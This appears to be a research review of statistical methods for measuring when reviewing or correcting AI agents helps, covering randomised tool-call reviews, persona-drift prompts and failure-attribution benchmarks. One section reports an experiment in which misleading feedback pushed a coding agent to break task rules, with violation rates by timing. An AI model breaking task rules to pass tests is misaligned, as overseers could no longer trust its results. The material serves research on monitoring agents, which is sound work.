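Suppose the refund agent has misread a delivery date, and the error appears in two successive tool calls. Reviewing either call corrects the error, but the run fails if neither is reviewed.

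| Quantity | Later reviews | Effect on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Blip of the first review, random continuation | Second call reviewed half the time | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Blip of the first review, no later reviews | None | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Gain from a policy of reviewing every such call | Both calls reviewed, compared with neither | 1 − 0 = 1 |

With random continuation, the first review looks less valuable because the second one rescues half of the runs that didn't get it. The measured effect therefore depends on the probability of review. If the experimenter reviewed 90% of calls instead of half, the effect of the first review would be only 0.1. Qian makes the same point about phone prompts. When prompts sent close together weaken each other, trials that send them at different rates will find different effects. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with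 Binary Outcomes* (2019) calls such an effect an "excursion" because it measures a departure from the trial's own way of assigning prompts.

Adding up blips doesn't generally give the gain from a policy. In the example, reviewing the second call also has an effect of 1 in a run where the first wasn't reviewed, so the two blips with no later reviews add up to 2, even though reviewing both calls can raise the chance of success only from 0 to 1.

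An intervention can also change how many opportunities follow. HeartSteps doesn't send suggestions to people who are driving, and *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2016) defines effects for people who are not always available. In an agent's run, a review that replaces a bad call may save the agent from making several more calls. With random continuation, the blip includes the loss of any benefit that reviewing those calls would have brought.

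### Inverse-probability weighting

If later reviews stay random, the coin flips are almost enough to estimate the effect. Let A be 1 if a review took place and 0 if it didn't, and let e be the probability of a review. Then

effect = average of [A·Y / e − (1 − A)·Y / (1 − e)]

Dividing each outcome by the probability of the choice made gives more weight to the rarer choice, so that both groups represent the same set of histories. With a fair coin, every outcome is doubled, then added if there was a review and subtracted if there wasn't.

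These scores are noisy, so Sawarni and colleagues add predictions of the outcome with a review, m₁, and without one, m₀:

score = m₁ − m₀ + A·(Y − m₁) / e − (1 − A)·(Y − m₀) / (1 − e)

The predictions for each run come from a model trained on other runs. Because the experimenter knows e, poor predictions add noise but don't bias the average. Suppose the chance of success is 70% with a review and 60% without one. Both formulas then give an average effect of 0.10, but perfect predictions lower the variance of a single score from 2.59 to 0.90, so the experiment needs only about a third as many runs.

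Weighting can also estimate the effect of a review with no further reviews after it, by using only the runs in which every later coin flip came up "no review". But with ten later decisions, only one run in 1,024 qualifies, and each one must be counted 1,024 times, so a few unusual runs would determine the result.

### g-estimation

g-estimation avoids these huge weights by working backwards. It estimates the effect of a review at the last decision and subtracts that effect from the outcome of every run that had one. It then uses the corrected outcomes to estimate the effect of a review at the decision before, and so on to the start. For a continuation with no later reviews,

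corrected Y at step t = Y − sum over later steps j of A(j)·b(j)

where b(j) is the blip at step j. The average difference in corrected Y between runs with and without a review at step t is then the blip at t. To estimate the effect under some other policy, one replaces A(j) with A(j) − π(j), where π(j) is 1 if the policy would review that call and 0 otherwise. Sawarni and colleagues adapt a version by Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, which lets machine-learning models make the supporting predictions.

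Every run now contributes to the estimate, but the method requires the extra assumption that the true blips depend on the history according to a specified formula. In the customer-service experiment, this formula is a weighted sum of 24 features, including which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call had returned an error. The weights can differ between four phases of the task.

In the example of the misread delivery date, suppose the formula gives the second review the same effect in every run. Its average effect is 0.5, since half of the runs have already had the first review and no longer need it. After subtracting 0.5 from every run with a second review, the average outcome is 0.75 with the first review and 0.25 without it. The first review therefore seems to have an effect of 0.5, but its true effect without later reviews is 1.

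The customer-service formula includes a feature for whether an earlier review changed a call, which would handle this case. But the researchers chose the features by hand and may have missed others. For random continuation, they could compare the formula's results with those from weighting, and the two nearly agreed. They warn that this agreement does not show that the formula is right for other continuations.

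### Reviewing a customer-service agent

In τ-bench Retail, a simulated online shop, an agent handles requests such as cancelling or exchanging an order. Sawarni and colleagues tested two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, with 2,280 runs each. The reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, was given the shop's policy, the conversation and the agent's proposed call, but couldn't look anything up. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

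With GPT-5 nano, review raised the success rate both for calls that read data and for calls that changed it. The effect was clearly positive for identifying customers, retrieving order details, cancelling orders and changing items, but uncertain for searching the catalogue and changing payments. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect across all calls that read data was close to zero, but the effect was positive for calls that looked up account details.

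The researchers then checked the g-estimation results directly by running GPT-5 nano 456 times under each of nine policies, each of which reviewed only one kind of call. Both the direct results and the estimates from the coin-flip data showed that all nine policies did better than never reviewing, and the two confidence intervals overlapped for every policy. For eight of the nine, the direct result was inside the g-estimation interval.

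Eight out of nine is about what one would expect if both methods were accurate. When two unbiased estimates are equally precise, one falls inside the other's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because both contain sampling error. However, the check could easily miss moderate errors. With 456 runs for each policy, another 456 without reviews, and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error for a directly measured gain would be about 6.5 percentage points. The nine comparisons are also not independent, because underestimating success without reviews would make all nine policies look better.

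If its estimates are accurate enough, g-estimation can evaluate each new policy by reusing the same 2,280 runs. Testing nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, and testing a tenth policy would take several hundred more.

### A useful review hidden in an average

ToolSandbox simulates a phone on which an agent sends messages, sets reminders and changes settings. It scores each run by how closely the agent's actions and replies meet the task's requirements. Sawarni and colleagues collected 3,096 runs per model and estimated effects for 33 tools and broader groups of tools.

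For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the "time and calculations" group raised the score by 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A developer who saw only the group average might have decided not to review any of these calls. If the timestamp tool accounted for a quarter of the group's calls and review did nothing for the rest, the average would be about 1.7 points, close to the observed 1.8.

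But searching through many tools will also turn up effects that aren't real. If review had no effect on any of the 33 tools and the results were independent, there would still be a 57% chance that at least one interval lay entirely above zero. Effects picked out because they are striking also tend to be overestimated. The researchers don't correct their intervals for multiple comparisons, and they recommend a separate trial for promising tools. That seems right for the timestamp tool, and a policy of reviewing only timestamp calls would be easy to test.

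### Does misleading feedback matter more near the end?

The coding experiment tested when an agent is easiest to mislead. An agent based on Qwen3.5 Flash had up to six attempts at each programming problem, and half of the runs used tests that contradicted each other. After each of the first five failed attempts, a coin flip determined whether the agent received a neutral note or misleading feedback that encouraged it to break the rules of the task. The researchers analysed 1,218 runs, recording whether their checks had detected a violation by the end of each run.

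| Situation when the feedback arrived | Increase in violations, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth failed attempt | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than half of the tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% of the tests passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the agent is easier to mislead when it has fewer attempts left. The two estimates differ by 6.1 points, but if we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 13, so the evidence is weaker than the estimates alone suggest.

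The two estimates also come from different mixes of runs. A run ends when the agent succeeds, reports inconsistent tests or commits a detected violation, so only runs that kept failing reach the fifth attempt. Suppose misleading feedback raises violations by 10 points in one type of run, regardless of when it arrives, and has no effect in other runs. If that type makes up a third of the runs after the first failure and 94% after the fifth, the average effects would be 3.3 and 9.4 points, even though timing makes no difference. Selection could also make the late effect look smaller than it would be for a typical run, because agents that are easily misled may break a rule early and drop out.

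The coin flips make each estimate a fair measure of how the feedback affected the runs that received it at that point. But they don't establish that a difference between two points is due to timing, because the experiment didn't randomise which runs got that far. The same caution applies to the difference by test progress, even though it is statistically clearer, because agents that pass nearly all the tests may more often be stuck on the contradictory ones, which they cannot pass honestly.

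The two effects are also hard to compare because different numbers of coin flips follow them. No more notes follow the fifth failure, so 9.4 points is the effect of misleading feedback compared with none from then on. Up to four more coin flips follow the first failure, and a run that reaches all four has a 94% chance of receiving misleading feedback at least once more, whichever note followed the first failure. The 3.3 points therefore partly measure the effect of adding one misleading note to a run that would probably have had some anyway, much as a later review hid the value of the first one in the refund example. g-estimation can remove this difference by estimating each effect as if no misleading notes came later, but the result then depends on the formula used for the blips.

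An agent might behave differently when it has only one attempt left. To test this, an experimenter could copy a run after its third failure, allow one more attempt in some copies and three in others, and randomise the feedback in both groups. Counting violations only in the next submission would measure both groups over the same span.

### Intervening when drift appears

Instead of intervening by coin flip or on a fixed schedule, an experimenter can monitor the agent and intervene when something seems to be going wrong. In September 2026, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues) tested this with four language models playing a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Four model judges rated the symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four messages. Without any intervention, the models gradually stopped showing the symptoms in their instructions over 28 messages,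 and the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

On the fixed schedule, the model received a corrective prompt after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. In the drift-triggered conditions, it received one whenever its score had moved at least 4.3 or 4.4 points from its first rating, depending on the severity of the symptoms. The prompt either repeated the whole description of the student or briefly reminded the model to follow it. In another condition, a separate model wrote instructions about the symptoms that had drifted. Each condition had 200 conversations.

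| Prompt | Timing | Median number of prompts | Change in score per rating, from the second on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | −2.39 |
| Full description | Fixed | 3 | −1.56 |
| Full description | When drift appeared | 4 | −1.47 |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 3 | −1.86 |
| Short reminder | When drift appeared | 5 | −1.74 |
| Tailored instructions | When drift appeared | 3 | −0.32 |

Every prompt slowed the decline, but drift-triggered prompts were not clearly better than prompts on a fixed schedule. Scores fell 0.11 points per rating more slowly with drift-triggered prompts, but the interval ran from 0.08 points faster to 0.29 points slower (adjusted p = 0.77). The drift-triggered conditions also used more prompts, which might explain even a small advantage. The threshold was so easy to cross that the monitor did little to pick the right moments to prompt. Leins and colleagues therefore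 limit their conclusion to this trigger. They also note that a trigger can respond only after some drift has occurred, while a schedule can act before drift builds up.

This experiment compares whole policies, so it doesn't measure the effect of a prompt at any one point. But each prompt's effect seems to have been brief. On the fixed schedule, the average score changed by less than one point between ratings when a prompt came between them, and fell by about five points when none did, although the second figure includes the early decline before any prompt. Drift-triggered prompts did better at the fourth and sixth ratings, the ones with no scheduled prompt just before them. An experimenter who measured the outcome only at one of those ratings could have concluded that monitoring for drift was the better policy.

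The tailored instructions reduced the rate of decline by 87%, so monitoring may be more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it. However, the model that wrote the instructions was given the judges' ratings of the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so it may have steered the student towards scoring well on those symptoms. Leins and colleagues also didn't test tailored instructions on a fixed schedule, which would have shown whether the trigger was necessary.

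## Failure logs labelled by people and by models

Re-execution and coin-flip trials both need a system that still runs. Often only a log of the failure is left, because a website has changed, the money is spent or nobody saved a snapshot. Someone then has to read the log and judge which step was responsible. Researchers have collected such judgements into benchmarks and used them to test whether language models can make the same judgements.

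### Who&When

Most methods for this task report their scores on Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues built in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together on research and web tasks. In 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps, a program assembled the team for the task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed, and are mostly much longer, with an average of 51.6 steps.

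Annotators read each log and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. They didn't rerun the system, so each label is an expert opinion about what would have happened. According to Ma and colleagues, the annotators were uncertain in 15 to 30% of cases and initially disagreed on about 20%, then settled their differences by discussion.

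Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked language models to find the labelled agent and step in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names both.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same for that half, until one step remains.

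Repeatedly halving the log and reading it step by step are both more likely to fail as the log gets longer. Halving a 52-step log down to one step takes about six decisions, and if each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time. A model that reads step by step and wrongly stops at 5% of harmless steps has a 23% chance of reaching a mistake at step 30.

The best accuracies in 2025 were 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. The step accuracy is close to chance. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report that random guessing identifies the step in 19.1% of the short runs and 4.2% of the long ones, which averages to about 14% over all 184 runs.

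### Longer logs

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran the three methods with current models. The table shows the percentage of steps that GLM-5.3-Flash identified correctly, with the average length of the runs in brackets. LongRCA Bench is a newer collection of 1,140 failed runs.

| Method | Who&When, short runs (8.7) | Who&When, long runs (51.6) | LongRCA Bench (156) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 12.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
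| Step by step | 35.7 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Binary search | 36.5 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| CoLFA | 54.8 | 29.3 | 23.6 |

Every method does worse on longer runs. Length may not explain the whole drop on LongRCA Bench, because the models received the correct answer to the task only on Who&When. Accuracy at naming the agent falls less steeply than accuracy at naming the step, probably because a longer log adds many more steps than agents to choose from. When the model read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 65.1%, 53.4% and 37.8% of runs.

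CoLFA, the researchers' own method, selects steps by working backwards from the final result through handoffs between agents and through numbers or names that reappear. The model reads the selected steps in detail and the rest in outline, then picks one of the selected steps as its answer. This uses fewer tokens than reading the whole log, but on LongRCA Bench the answer is still 35 steps from the labelled step on average.

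### The best scores of late 2026

The leading methods now score similarly on Who&When. RAFFLES, which Luo and colleagues also reran, repeatedly proposes and criticises candidate steps. EMFA is the method of Liao and colleagues. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint or a substitute message about the failure. It draws a graph of how the error may have spread and estimates the effect of a repair by deleting steps from the graph, without rerunning the agent. The table shows step accuracy in per cent.

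| Method | Model | Short runs | Long runs | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.8 | 29.3 | 46.7 |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4 | 32.8 | 46.2 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 32.8 | 44.6 |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.6 | 36.2 | 44.0 |
| SIRCA | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 51.6 | 25.9 | 43.5 |

This is a large improvement on 14%, but the ranking is weak evidence that one method is better than another. The first and third rows differ by only four runs, and CoLFA and RAFFLES were given the correct answers to the tasks, while EMFA was not.

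Stronger models don't clearly do better. EMFA scored 50.0% on the short runs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and about 40% with three newer models. Jiang and colleagues tested SIRCA with five recent models and likewise found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy.

Some of the early difficulty came more from the prompt than from understanding failures. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long runs from 6% to 24% by numbering the log's steps in the all-at-once prompt and adding a short reminder of the instructions that the annotators had followed.

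### Fuller records

Who&When's logs include what each agent wrote but not the input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's runs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs of three systems. It includes each agent's full input, the tool logs, the settings and what is needed to run the systems again. Its labels mark the point where failure became inevitable.

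Removing the inputs and settings lowered step accuracy from 30% to 17% and agent accuracy from 66% to 54%.

Letting the method rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. But the score measures agreement with the human labels, so a method loses a point if it trusts a rerun that reveals a wrong label. The small gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that rerunning is of little use.

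### Separating the symptom from its source

The step where a failure becomes visible may only repeat an earlier error. EMFA therefore looks for the final wrong answer, traces it back through the steps whose information went into it, and reads those steps in order. A language model marks which steps introduced, passed on or corrected an error. A separate search looks for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Without that search, accuracy on the short runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

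In the last stage, a model judges whether repairing each of up to four candidate steps would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues call this "counterfactual verification", but the model only predicts the outcome, and they state that they don't replay the environment. The model also follows fixed rules for assigning responsibility, for example when one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. These rules can bring its answers closer to the annotators' conventions without identifying causes any better.

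### Runs with several faulty steps

The failure in the four-step refund run required both the wrong approval at step 2 and the missed review at step 4. If a benchmark labels only one of these steps as the cause, a model that names the other gets no credit, the same score as a model that names the greeting.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, allow a run to have several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps, but their test of step accuracy still uses one faulty agent and one faulty step per run. ASCon is a trained network that combines each step with its neighbours and with a summary of what the same agent did elsewhere. The test runs come from TracerTraj, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues created for AgenTracer by correcting failed runs and planting errors in successful ones. ASCon found the right agent in 81.0% of these runs and the right step in 63.3%, while a language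 model given the whole run in one prompt found the right step in 20.5%.

These scores are not comparable with those on Who&When. ASCon learned from runs with the same kind of labels as the test runs, so it may partly be recognising what planted errors look like. But it also improved the step accuracy of prompted language models on other data by 12.5% or more, which suggests that it learned something more general.

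SIRCA's second test scores several causes per run. It uses 50 logs from work on telecommunications networks, and in each log a user complained about the agent's work. On average, the method found 36% of a run's labelled causes, and only about 20% of the steps it named were labelled causes. Finding every contributing step seems much harder than finding one.

### How far annotators agree

Annotators still disagree when they have full records. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement before discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had led to failure. Only 16.2% of the marked steps were chosen by all three, and 56.1% were chosen by just one.

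Ma and colleagues relabelled 29 runs from Who&When and considered the original label uncertain in 14 of them. Several of these runs had more than one problem:

- In nine, the agents had started again with a new plan, and each attempt could contain its own decisive mistake.
- In five, the fault lay between two agents. In one case, the coordinator told the browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
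- In seven, they could find no clear error at the labelled step.

They then compared the accuracy of two models on the clear and the uncertain cases.

| Model | 15 clear cases | 14 uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

The newer model did better on the clear cases and worse on the uncertain ones. The samples are very small, but one would expect this pattern if a better reader disagreed with doubtful labels more often. It may also partly explain why stronger models don't score higher on the whole benchmark.

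The annotators of *LongRCA Bench* typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run, and the final quality control removed runs whose cause remained ambiguous. This should make the labels more reliable, but it also limits the scores to failures with a reasonably clear cause. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a language model proposes candidate errors, and a single annotator checks them and labels the run. This makes long logs manageable, but disagreement between annotators can't be measured, and the annotator may be inclined to accept the model's suggestions.

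*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) gives an example of that risk. One author reviewed 200 causes that a language model had proposed and accepted all of them. These labels name a type of cause, not a step. For the group of labels that depended on evidence from the run, the accepted causes agreed poorly with the original ones (a kappa of 0.33, on a scale similar to alpha's). But in 51 of the 63 cases where the reviewer could determine a cause, both labels pointed to the same broad kind of repair, which may be enough agreement for someone who wants to fix an agent.

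### Learning the labelling rules

A model can also score well by learning where annotators usually put the label. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares published scores with rules that ignore a run's content, such as always naming the first or last step. On Who&When, naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the short runs. Naming the last step is right in about 12% of the long runs, which is higher than the best original result of 8.8%. The leading methods of 2026 score well above both rules, so they must be using something in the logs besides position.

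Other benchmarks are much easier to exploit. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures of a customer-service agent in simulated airline and retail tasks. For each point in a run, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final database. In 66 of the failures, or 11%, a step made success impossible. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible. By convention, their labels for these failures mark the point where the agent gave up, so always naming the last step was right 96% of the time in one set of retail runs.

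Mistral-Small-24B agreed with the labels in 41% of one set of airline runs when it wasn't given the convention that giving up counts as the decisive step. Giving it that rule raised agreement on the same logs to 85%, still slightly below the 88% from always naming the last step.

Detailed annotation guidelines can have a similar effect. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark a set of contributing steps, so they don't have to choose just one. If the agent keeps repeating an unsuccessful search, they mark every attempt after the first. A model could learn to find these steps by looking for duplicates, even though removing any one of them might not change the outcome.

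### Checking labels by intervention

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. Very few studies test the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a running system to an intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

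*TrajAudit* (2026), on coding agents, most directly measures how well human labels agree with interventions. Two annotators labelled the earliest decisive error and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.78. In a random sample of 30 runs, the researchers then replaced the labelled step with a corrected one, without consulting the reference solution, and kept everything before it unchanged. All 30 runs succeeded.

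With 30 successes out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate has a lower bound of about 88%. This is good evidence that correcting the labelled step is usually enough to make the run succeed, but weaker evidence that the labelled step is the right one, because correcting a different step might have worked too. Checking this would also require correcting other steps and rerunning the agent with no correction. Since the sample is all coding tasks, where annotators agreed fairly well, the result may not carry over to the more ambiguous runs in Who&When.

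*Who&When Pro* gets its labels from interventions. It produced each of its 12,326 failed runs by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserting an error and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes an error only if it turned success into failure. Every label therefore agrees with the result of an intervention.

Even this selection can leave some wrong labels if the later steps vary by chance. Suppose half of the inserted errors always cause failure and the other half are harmless, but the agent fails 20% of the time anyway. Out of 100 attempts, 50 fail because of the error and 10 fail by chance, so 10 of the 60 labels (17%) are wrong. Rerunning the later steps several times with and without the error would reveal most of these cases.

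Another drawback is that the files can reveal the inserted errors. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove information from the benchmark that showed where the errors were. Giving each run a single correct answer also remains a problem, since *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the runs have several acceptable answers.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by replaying the run instead of comparing the diagnosis with a label. A diagnosis gets credit if it leads to an intervention that works, so two different diagnoses can both be right. Because the intervention doesn't have to address the earliest cause, this is a better test of whether a diagnosis is useful than of whether it explains how the failure began. The method also requires a system that can run again. When only a log remains, researchers could check a random sample of labels on a similar system that still runs, which would give at least a rough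 idea of how far to trust the rest.
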